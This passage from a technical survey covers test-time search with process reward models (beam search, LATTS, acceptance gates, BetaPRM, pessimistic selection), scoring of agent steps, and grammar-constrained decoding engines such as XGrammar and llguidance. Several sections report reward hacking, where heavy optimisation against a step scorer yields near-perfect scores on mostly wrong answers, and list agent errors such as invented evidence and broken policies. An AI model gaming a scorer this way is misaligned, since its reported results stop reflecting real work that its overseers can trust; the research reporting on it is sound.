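However, pruning is permanent, so if the scorer underrates an unusual but correct opening, the search never returns to it. One remedy is lookahead, in which the generator continues each candidate for k more steps before the scorer judges the result. This gives the scorer more information, but the generator must write up to k + 1 steps for each candidate.

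Best-of-N is the limiting case of beam search in which the whole solution counts as one step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes best-of-N as a search of depth one and width N and warns that searching too widely with an imperfect scorer can lower accuracy.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, showed early on that the best method depends on the problem. Beam search helped most with harder problems and small compute budgets, while best-of-N was often better on easy problems. They matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to estimated difficulty. But they estimated difficulty from the average PRM score of many sampled solutions, and that sampling also takes computation.

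### Rejecting a step and trying again

Difficulty also varies between the steps of a solution. Substituting a number into a formula rarely needs 16 attempts, while choosing the right theorem might. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples one step at a time and resamples a step only if it is rejected.

In the simplest version, the generator proposes a step and the scorer gives it a score r between 0 and 1. The system then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the step if the number is below r. Otherwise, the generator proposes another step. Suppose the generator proposes a wrong step 60% of the time, with a score of 0.2, and a right step 40% of the time, with a score of 0.9. Each attempt has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 probability of producing an accepted wrong step and a 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 probability of producing an accepted right step, so 75% of accepted steps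 are right. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the average score, here 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1. With an average score of 0.9, it would be about 1.1.

A stricter version accepts a step only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. Uscidda and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.99 gave the most accurate single solutions. When they sampled many solutions to MATH500 problems and took a weighted vote, looser rules did better because the solutions were more varied.

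At some positions, the model never generates an acceptable step. After 32 failed attempts, LATTS can stop and return "I don't know", keep the best of the rejected steps, go back one step, or start again. Going back one step gave the best balance of accuracy and computation. Stopping or keeping the best rejected step took less computation but was less accurate.

On MATH500, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator, LATTS reached 50% accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens that beam search needed. With 32 solutions per problem, the small model matched the accuracy of a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B. But the scorer had 7 billion parameters, and the token counts exclude its computation. LATTS called the scorer about 20 times per problem, compared with 80 for beam search.

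Xiong and colleagues tried to do without a separate scorer. They added a small set of trainable weights, which they call an acceptance gate, to the generator. The weights are active only while the model judges a step, so the way it writes doesn't change. The procedure is:

1. The generator writes a step of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. The gate scores the step, and the system keeps it if the score reaches a threshold.
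3. Otherwise the system discards the step and samples another from the same point. After eight failed attempts it keeps the one with the highest score.
4. After 12 rejections in one solution, the system accepts every further step without checking.

On Qwen3-14B the gate rejected 21% of candidate steps. At that rate each accepted step should take 1/0.79, or about 1.27, attempts, and the measured figure was 1.3. The average results on the five contest sets were:

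| Method | Qwen3-14B | Distilled Llama, 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Tokens relative to one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% | 1.00 |
| Random rejection | 54.5% | 20.9% | 60.3% | 1.14–1.26 |
| LATTS | 56.2% | 24.8% | 56.3% | 1.11–1.14 |
| Acceptance gate | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% | 1.21–1.40 |
| Majority vote of eight | 62.4% | 30.2% | 70.6% | 7.34–8.11 |

The gate roughly matched an eight-solution vote on two of the models and fell 3.8 points short on gpt-oss-20b, using about a sixth of the tokens in each case. A full evaluation run on Qwen3-14B took 1.26 hours with the gate, 1.09 hours without it and 8.81 hours with the vote. The random-rejection results show that resampling alone doesn't explain the gain. LATTS hardly helped these stronger models, in contrast to its results on small Llama models.

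Much of the gate's success seems to come from training it on alternatives to the same step. A scorer can look accurate just by giving easy problems high scores and hard problems low ones, but that doesn't help it choose between two candidates for the next line of one solution. When Xiong and colleagues left out the training on such pairs, accuracy on Qwen3-14B fell by 6.1 points.

Step length also mattered. With steps of 256 or 512 tokens, the gate gave no real improvement over a single solution, while steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens all gave about 64%. Training took about 200 hours on a multi-GPU server for each generator, so the method suits a model that will answer very many questions. The five test sets are small, with 293 problems in all and only 30 to 33 in each of three sets, although Xiong and colleagues averaged over three runs.

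### Stopping when the score is reliable

Best-of-N can also save computation by sampling less on easy questions. A high score alone is a poor reason to stop sampling, because the score may be unreliable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) presents BetaPRM, a scorer that gives two numbers for each step. The usual score, μ, estimates the probability that a solution continued from that step will succeed, and κ indicates how reliable that estimate is.

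Together the two numbers define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

BetaPRM predicts a score μ and a concentration κ, with a higher κ meaning less uncertainty about the score. When μ is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.05 if κ is 63. BetaPRM learns both values from how many of 16 continuations succeed. If 12 succeed, an ordinary PRM uses exactly 0.75 as its target, while BetaPRM learns a distribution that makes 12 successes likely. Its training penalises a high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate.

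To choose an answer, the system first samples four solutions. For each one, it averages μ − 0.5σ over the steps to get a cautious score, then subtracts and adds 0.3 times the average σ to get a lower and an upper bound. It stops sampling if the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound. Suppose the leader averages μ = 0.85 and σ = 0.05, and its closest rival averages μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.15. The leader's lower bound is 0.81 and the rival's upper bound is 0.72, so sampling stops. If the leader's σ were 0.25, its lower bound would be 0.65, below the rival's 0.72, and sampling would continue.

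The system builds the next four samples from the strongest rival solution. It cuts that solution at the first step that looks bad, or at the most uncertain step if none does, and has the generator write new continuations from there. It repeats this until one solution is clearly ahead or the total reaches 16 samples.

Li and colleagues compared this procedure with a fixed best-of-16 on four benchmarks of maths and reasoning problems with images. The procedure used 16.76% to 33.57% fewer tokens, depending on the benchmark and the scorer, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Stopping after the first batch would save about 75% of the tokens on a problem, so the procedure must have stopped that early on fewer than half of the problems.

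The reliability estimate was essential to this result. With an ordinary PRM, stopping on a large lead in score saved even more tokens, but accuracy on one benchmark, MathVision, was 21.4%, compared with 26.0% for BetaPRM. Early stopping itself also improved accuracy, since the extra candidates generated without it sometimes misled the scorer. Li and colleagues tested only problems with images because the one public dataset they knew of that recorded the number of successful continuations was for such problems. The savings on text-only problems are therefore unknown.

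Another option is to choose how many samples to draw for each problem before generating complete solutions. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes one such method, QR-PRM, which uses a calibration set to correct the scorer's estimates for a particular generator. This could avoid unnecessary samples on easier problems. If each independent sample is right 80% of the time, two samples give a 96% chance of at least one right answer. If each is right only 10% of the time, it takes 29 samples to pass 95%.

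### Scoring the actions of tool-using agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, running commands or changing a customer's booking. Its steps are harder to label than lines of algebra because a reasonable search may find nothing. *AgentProcessBench*, by Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), therefore uses three labels:

- +1 for a step that is correct and advances the task
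- 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid page that fails to load
- −1 for a wrong or harmful step, such as inventing evidence, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged

Every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. The benchmark has 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 agent runs. Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

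Fan and colleagues asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. The models they examined in detail gave +1 too often, both to wrong steps and to neutral ones. Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise.

The labels were still useful for choosing among runs. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for assistants, Fan and colleagues had several models judge eight runs per task. They compared accepting the first run that the judge considered successful with a two-stage rule that used the step labels to choose among all the runs that passed:

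| Judge | Verdict on the outcome only | Highest share of +1 steps | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

The two-stage rule beat the outcome verdict with every judge. But majority voting, which needs no judge, reached 49.1%, so only the two strongest judges gave a clear improvement over it. On 77.4% of tasks, at least one of the eight runs succeeded. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 tasks, in which case the best result is only eight tasks better than majority voting.

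Choosing among finished runs works in a test environment, where mistakes have no consequences. In real use, an agent that sends an email in each of eight runs has sent eight emails, and choosing the best run afterwards can't undo the other seven. In mathematics, a bad step that the scorer misses wastes some tokens, but a later check or a vote can still correct it. The system has to check an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, before carrying it out. It can sample several proposed actions, score them and carry out only one, or it can hold an action back until its score is high enough.

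How high depends on the cost of a mistake. Let s be the probability that an action is sound, and suppose that carrying out a harmful action costs H times as much as holding back a sound one. Holding back is better when

(1 − s) × H > s, or equivalently s < H / (H + 1)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. When a harmful action is 100 times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 0.99. A scorer biased towards approval is therefore most dangerous where the stakes are highest, because it approves harmful actions more often than its scores imply. A check made before an action may also be less accurate than the benchmark figures, because it has only the steps so far. The judges in *AgentProcessBench* had the complete run, including what happened after each step, although their instructions told them to ignore hindsight.

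## Why step scoring fails on some problems and with too much sampling

Sampling more solutions gives best-of-N more right answers, but also more wrong ones, and it chooses wrongly if the scorer rates even one of them above all the right ones. Past a certain point, using more computation to draw samples can lower accuracy. Researchers often call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning for getting a high score without doing the intended task. In sampling, the scorer's mistakes become easier to find because there are more candidates, even though nothing is trying to fool it.

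### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the highest-scored right answer beats the highest-scored wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, build their analysis on this comparison. Suppose that, for one problem, the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the scores of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the top right score and the top wrong score are about

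μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) and μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

With few samples, the means matter most. As n grows, the spread matters more, and the group with the wider spread eventually produces the highest score. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the two top scores are equal when √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w) / (σ_w − σ_c). Solving for n gives the turning point:

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

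If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point n* is about 7 samples. With the same difference in means, n* rises to about 259 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and to about 268,000, more than anyone would draw, if they differ by 0.2. A small change in the scorer can therefore change n* by several orders of magnitude.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of the best number of samples, partly because it doesn't include the fraction of samples that are right. If only 5% are right, wrong answers have nineteen times as many chances to get a high score as right ones, so the top wrong score can match the top right score with fewer samples.

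Other combinations of mean and spread give other patterns:

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises steadily |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

To see which patterns occur in practice, Yano and colleagues took 2,878 problem-generator pairs in maths and programming and scored 10,000 stored answers for each pair with several reward models. Right answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, and wrong answers often had the wider spread. When both are true, accuracy rises and then falls. The reward models were all outcome models, so the experiment did not test PRMs. The argument should also apply to them, since best-of-N reduces their step scores to one number per solution.

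False approvals can also limit accuracy without making it fall as more samples are drawn. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scorer that passes or fails each solution. Suppose 30 of 100 samples are right, and the scorer passes all of those plus 20% of the 70 wrong ones. That leaves 44 candidates, so a random pick is right 68% of the time. Drawing a thousand samples would not change that proportion. If the scorer instead failed half of the right solutions but never passed a wrong one, the system would only need more samples to find a right answer.

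PRMs often approve wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 69% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. They attributed this partly to unbalanced training data, since 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct. They retrained the scorer on pairs of steps to rank a correct step above an incorrect one in the same position. The share of wrong steps it approved fell to 47%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4% to 13%. The retrained scorer also chose better answers in best-of-N and beam search.

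### Stopping early and discounting high scores

The most direct remedy is to stop sampling near the turning point, but a system in use has no labels showing which answers are right, so it can't directly measure the score distributions of right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues instead fit two normal curves to the scores of the samples drawn so far and assume that the curve with the higher mean represents the right answers. After at least 32 samples, the system stops if the curve with the lower mean is also the wider one and the number of samples has reached the estimated n*.

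In tests with a scorer especially prone to overrating wrong answers, this rule gave better accuracy than ordinary best-of-N, with far fewer samples, on problems where accuracy would have declined with more sampling. It gave no improvement on problems where more sampling kept helping. Because the rule requires at least 32 samples, it acts too late if the turning point is at 7.

Another remedy is to rely less on the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first show why this might help, without assuming normal distributions. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on the generator's ordinary answers. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good reference policy by at most

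A/N + ε√N

Here A is larger when the generator rarely writes good answers. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because the samples also include more unusual answers, on which the scorer may be badly wrong. The sum is smallest when N is proportional to (A/ε)^(2/3). If A stays fixed, cutting the scorer's error to one eighth only quadruples the best N.

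Their alternative is pessimistic selection, which works like this:

1. Choose a setting β, which controls how cautious the selection is.
2. Find the cutoff at which the scores exceed it by β on average, counting scores below the cutoff as zero.
3. Draw an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

Suppose four answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.65, and the method picks the top answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5% of the time. If β is 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0.4, and the method picks the top three answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the shortfall has an upper limit that does not increase as N grows.

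The measured benefit of pessimistic selection depends on the scorer. With 8,192 samples per question from a small Phi model on grade-school maths, best-of-N with the smallest scorer lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the generator's ordinary answers, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. So the method mainly protects against a poor scorer. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each test. They note that many of the differences are not statistically significant.

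Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data, so its error can measure how unfamiliar an answer is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of that error from the answer's score.

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

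| Dataset | Scorer alone, best N | Scorer alone, N = 512 | Scorer with caution, N = 512 | Most familiar answer, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The caution penalty recovered 9.6 points on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, the best policy at 512 samples was to ignore the scorer and pick the most familiar answer, so using the scorer made results worse. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the wrong answer that the scorer rated highly did not follow the required format, and the penalty favoured a correct answer that did.

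### Why easy questions can suffer

A scorer can also do harm with a moderate number of samples if the question is easy for the generator. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted MATH-500 problems into five levels by how often the generator solved them in ten tries, then compared majority voting with best-of-N on 32 samples. Best-of-N did worse than the vote on the easiest problems and better on the hardest. A tree search that chose its final answer by score also did worse than the vote on the easier levels.

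If 28 of 32 samples are right, majority voting cannot fail, but best-of-N fails whenever one of the four wrong samples gets the highest score. A scorer that ranked solutions at random would make that mistake one time in eight. On a hard problem with four right samples and ten copies of the same wrong answer, majority voting is certain to fail, so best-of-N cannot do worse.

For most questions, the wrong answer with the highest score appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Li and colleagues suggest that scorers handle such rare answers badly because few like them appeared in the training data. This would also explain why best-of-N became steadily less accurate at higher sampling temperatures, which produce more unusual answers, while voting stayed about as accurate until the temperature passed 0.9.

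Their remedy, CRISP, uses score-weighted voting, so that one high score counts for less. If every sample agrees, CRISP returns that answer without using the scorer. Otherwise it samples again, starting from the opening steps of high-scoring solutions. The same PRM served both scored methods in this comparison on competition maths:

| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-N | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
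| Qwen2.5-3B | 64% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 62% | 67% |

CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-N on these problems but took roughly one and a half times as long, because its rounds have to run one after another.

### Step scorers outside mathematics

Most of the evidence for step scorers comes from mathematics, where steps are comparatively easy to check. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared step and outcome scorers across 14 subjects, including law and health, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. They trained two versions of each scorer, one that outputs only a number and one that writes a critique first.

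In mathematics, the step scorer without critiques beat the matching outcome scorer, as in earlier work. Across the 14 subjects, those two did about equally well. The outcome scorer with critiques did best overall, and the step scorer with critiques did worst. Lee and colleagues also compared each scorer's gain over majority voting in a subject with the average number of steps in that subject's solutions:

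| Scorer | Correlation between gain and solution length | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, number only | 0.316 | 0.0005 |
| Step, number only | −0.058 | 0.0005 |
| Outcome, with critiques | 0.399 | 0.0571 |
| Step, with critiques | −0.608 | 0.0306 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so only the −0.608 is firm evidence. The best scorer sampled ten critiques per solution and took over a hundred times as long as those that output only a number. A plain outcome scorer is an attractive choice outside mathematics when speed matters, since it roughly matches the plain step scorer and needs no step labels.

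Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the weak results of step scorers. One is noisy labels. Expert labels for steps in law or medicine are expensive, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was used to find the first bad step in the training data. To test the effect of labelling errors, they randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The step scorer without critiques got much worse, while the one with critiques was more robust.

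The step scorer with critiques had a different problem with its labels. A critique was kept for training only if its verdicts agreed with the step labels, and critiques of long solutions often didn't. This left 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome scorer, mostly of solutions shorter than those in the test set. The scorer's gains were smallest in the subjects where this mismatch in length was largest.

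The other explanation is that scoring errors compound with length. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and a solution passes only if every step does. A correct ten-step solution then passes 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a correct 50-step solution passes only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). For the longer solution to pass 82% of the time, the scorer could wrongly reject only 0.4% of correct steps. A short wrong solution can therefore beat a long correct one.

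Lee and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a step scorer's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome scorer's error stays within a fixed limit. But they assume that the random part of the outcome scorer's error does not grow with length, which is much of what they need to prove. Their measurements are better evidence. On longer solutions, step scorers became considerably worse than outcome scorers at judging whether the final answer was right.

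Longer solutions also leave more room for a model to make a mistake and then fix it. Such repaired solutions made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, and step scorers did particularly badly on them because they are trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong. Treating repaired solutions this way is a fault in a system that only has to return the right answer.

### Tests with altered text

If a step scorer checks reasoning, its score should fall when the reasoning no longer fits the question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and one from Skywork. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions in several ways and compared the scores before and after.

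When the researchers reworded solutions or changed their length without changing their meaning, most scores appropriately moved by less than 0.1. When they paired a solution with the wrong question, the Skywork scorer typically lowered its score by about 0.8, but the Qwen scorer mostly kept its score high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen scorer gave some solutions the lowest possible score but hardly changed its score for many others. The Skywork scorer penalized these assumptions less overall.

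In ordinary best-of-N, every sample responds to the same prompt, so a solution is unlikely to address an entirely different question. But a model can misread a condition and then reason flawlessly about a slightly different problem, and the Qwen result suggests that its scorer could miss this. The two scorers also miss different errors, so a high score from one does not rule out an error that the other would catch. Tiwari and colleagues also found that strong optimisation against a PRM can produce nearly perfect scores while almost all the answers are wrong.

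### Models that already reason at length

Many current models learn during training to write long solutions in which they check and correct their own work, so it is unclear whether a separate step scorer still adds anything. Li and colleagues recount that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, ran into reward hacking during reinforcement learning and used rule-based rewards to avoid it. However, a scorer that is unsafe to optimise against for thousands of training steps might still be good enough to choose among eight solutions.

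Li and colleagues compared the two approaches as alternatives, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. One version learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while the other used CRISP with a separate scorer:

| Task | Trained on R1's solutions | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 88% | 79% |
| Commonsense questions | 65% | 72% |
| Social reasoning | 66% | 66% |
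| Logic | 50% | 59% |

Training clearly beat the step scorer in mathematics, where step scorers have the most support, but the scorer did better on commonsense and logic. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a system uses both.

Xiong and colleagues did combine the two. On their three long-reasoning models, an existing PRM made little difference, but an acceptance gate trained for each model clearly helped. So step scoring can still help such models, though the scorer probably has to suit each model.

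Compounding errors may partly explain why the existing PRM did so little. If a scorer splits a 20,000-token solution into 200 steps and wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will pass a correct solution less than 2% of the time. With ten steps of 2,000 tokens each and the same false-alarm rate, it would pass a correct solution 82% of the time. Longer steps may be harder to score, but the gate worked only with steps of about 1,000 tokens or more.

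## How constrained decoding forces an output into a required format

Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of looking for them afterwards. This is possible because a program can check exactly whether a text fits a format, even while the text is incomplete, whereas a step scorer can only estimate whether reasoning is right.

The format usually comes as a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values an output must have. Most schemas describe JSON, a common text format for data. For example, {"risk": "low"} is a JSON record with one field.

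### From a schema to the permitted tokens

The software that enforces the format, usually called an engine, works in this order:

1. It translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that together describe every valid output.
2. It turns the grammar into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a character, and reading that character moves the automaton along the arrow.
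3. Before each token, it finds the tokens that the current state permits.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and the decoder picks a token.
6. The automaton reads the characters of that token and moves to a new state. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the output is complete.

Some states are accepting states, in which a valid text may end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state. The permitted tokens in state q are then

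V(q) = { w : reading all the characters of w from q ends in a live state }

Constrained decoding gives every token outside V(q), the set of permitted tokens, a probability of zero. It divides the model's probability p(w) for each permitted token w by the sum of p over V(q).

Suppose the field "risk" must be "low", "medium" or "high", and the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the value. The automaton for the rest of the value has 13 states: the start, ten unfinished words (l, lo, m, me, med and so on), the finished word, and the end of the value after the closing quotation mark. With a vocabulary of nine tokens, the first choice might look like this:

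| Token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 0.45 | No | 0 |
| med | 0.20 | Yes | 0.50 |
| high | 0.12 | Yes | 0.30 |
| lower | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| low | 0.06 | Yes | 0.15 |
| closing quotation mark | 0.03 | No | 0 |
| hi | 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 |
| ium | 0.01 | No | 0 |
| gh | 0.01 | No | 0 |

The engine blocks *lower* because, after l, o and w, the automaton accepts only a quotation mark. The permitted tokens have a combined probability of 0.40, called the feasible mass, and dividing each token's probability by 0.40 gives the last column. If the decoder draws *med*, the only permitted next token is *ium*, so its probability becomes 1 whatever probability the model assigned it. After *ium*, only the closing quotation mark is permitted. The result is "medium", although the model originally assigned the highest probability to "severe". Rescaling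 preserves the ratios between the permitted tokens' probabilities at each position, but it can distort the probabilities of complete answers.

### Tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols

Grammars describe characters and symbols such as names, numbers and brackets, while models generate tokens. *SGLang* (2023) notes that these symbols and tokens do not correspond one to one. In JSON, for example, a single token may contain both the quotation mark that closes a value and the comma after it. An engine that checked one grammar symbol at a time would wrongly block that token.

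*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives a Python example in which the model has written "def f", the start of a function definition. A standard parser would take f as the complete name of the function, but the next token might be "oo(", which extends the name to foo and opens the bracket after it. The engine therefore has to treat f as a possibly unfinished name and follow each candidate token character by character. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine that works on bytes, the smaller units that encode characters, because some tokens contain only part of a character.

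The same text can also correspond to several sequences of tokens. In the example above, the model can write "high" as one token or as *hi* followed by *gh*. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this problem in a method that translated the grammar's rules into tokens. It arose with three opening brackets in a row, which a tokeniser can split in several ways. Putting spaces between the brackets avoided the problem, but whether this works depends on the tokeniser. An automaton that reads characters or bytes accepts every split.

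### Why nested structures need a stack

A regular expression is a compact pattern for text, such as "19 followed by any two digits". They can describe lists of options, dates, decimal numbers, internet addresses and repeated items. An engine can turn any regular expression into an automaton with a finite number of states, like the one for "low", "medium" and "high".

Regular expressions cannot describe brackets nested to arbitrary depth. After "(((" a valid text needs exactly three closing brackets, so the finite automaton that checks the text must track how many are open, and its current state is its only memory. If it has 13 states and there are 14 possible depths, at least two depths must share a state. From that state it will accept the same endings for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A regular expression can handle nesting only up to a fixed depth, with each level written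 out separately.

A context-free grammar can describe nested structures because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a list can contain values, and a value can be another list. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, which has a stack as well as states. When a nested list opens, the automaton records on the stack where to return, and it removes that record when the list closes. This is enough for JSON and most programming language syntax. A context-free grammar can't enforce relations such as "the total must equal the sum of the items", which need a separate check.

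The grammar can also depend on the input. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* includes a task where the model must decide what a name in a sentence refers to, such as whether "DC" means direct current. The grammar for each sentence permits only the candidates for that name. Of the 14 language tasks for which the paper gives grammars, 13 need one that changes with the input.

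### Finding the permitted tokens quickly

The simplest engine tests every token in the vocabulary before each choice. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and Dong and colleagues found that an unoptimised pushdown automaton took about 66 milliseconds per token. In another of their tests, the model took about 6 milliseconds to produce a token.

Willard and Louf's method does this work before generation starts. It runs every token from every state of the automaton and stores the results in an index, which would have 13 rows for the "risk" field. During generation, the engine only looks up the row for the current state, which on average takes the same time however large the vocabulary is. Their open-source library, Outlines, uses this index.

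An index of this kind can't cover every possible stack of a pushdown automaton, because the stack can grow without limit. XGrammar therefore divides the tokens into two groups. Most tokens stay within the current grammar rule or enter a nested one, so the engine can determine in advance whether they are valid from the top of the stack alone. The others finish the current rule and continue into whatever surrounds it, so the engine has to check them against the full stack during generation. For JSON and Llama 3.1, this second group had 1,134 tokens, less than 1% of the vocabulary. Looking ahead at what can follow each rule reduced it to 120.

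With these and other changes, the time to find the permitted tokens fell from 66 milliseconds to 0.018 milliseconds. XGrammar also does this work on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so most of it adds no delay. With one request at a time and a JSON schema, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 6.3 milliseconds per token with XGrammar and 6.2 without it.

llguidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, does very little in advance. It uses an Earley parser, which keeps track of every way the text so far could fit the grammar, and works out the permitted tokens as it goes. Generation can therefore start almost immediately with a schema the engine has never seen.

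That matters for agents, because each request may offer the model a different set of tools, and each tool has its own schema. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but 95.6% of the smaller parts had already appeared. XGrammar-2 therefore stores the results for parts of grammars and reuses them. It also postpones most of the preparation for a state until the model reaches it, and leaves the text between tool calls unconstrained until the model writes the tag that opens a call. On a set of tool-calling conversations, it prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than a second. On the same conversations, llguidance took at least 0.25 milliseconds per token, and more than 1 millisecond in one of the two formats.

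### What the guarantee covers

If the engine implements the schema correctly, every partial output can still become a valid one, and every finished output is valid. This guarantees the output's format but not its accuracy. When Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small early model, for the year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only years from 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952 instead of the correct year, 1928.

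The large providers offer constrained decoding as a feature called structured outputs. OpenAI promises in *Structured outputs* that responses will always match the developer's schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same technique, under the name grammar-constrained sampling, for the inputs Claude sends to tools, and both companies list exceptions.

If the model reaches its token limit before writing the last bracket, constrained decoding produces only the beginning of a valid record. AWS warns that the JSON will then be incomplete even with structured outputs switched on. A grammar can't prevent this, because it usually allows text fields of any length.

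Refusals are another exception. If the model declines a request for safety reasons, Anthropic gives the refusal priority over the schema. The response still has a success status code, so the developer's program has to check the stop reason before reading the data. OpenAI marks refusals in a separate field (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*).

The guarantee also covers only the schema features that the provider supports. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numbers and on the length of text among the unsupported features. A schema for an age field can therefore require a number but can't enforce a range of 0 to 120. Anthropic's programming libraries can move such limits from the schema to the field's description. The model will probably follow the description, but the decoder doesn't enforce it.

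A new schema may also delay the first response. When OpenAI introduced the feature, it said the delay was under ten seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Its current guide describes the delay as limited to fine-tuned models in one place and as applying to any new schema in another. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so a schema in regular use causes the delay only once.

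### How often the output is valid

To test these promises, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. They gave each engine 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 seconds to generate an output. The table shows the share of schemas for which the output was valid:

| Engine | Tool calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
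| None | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
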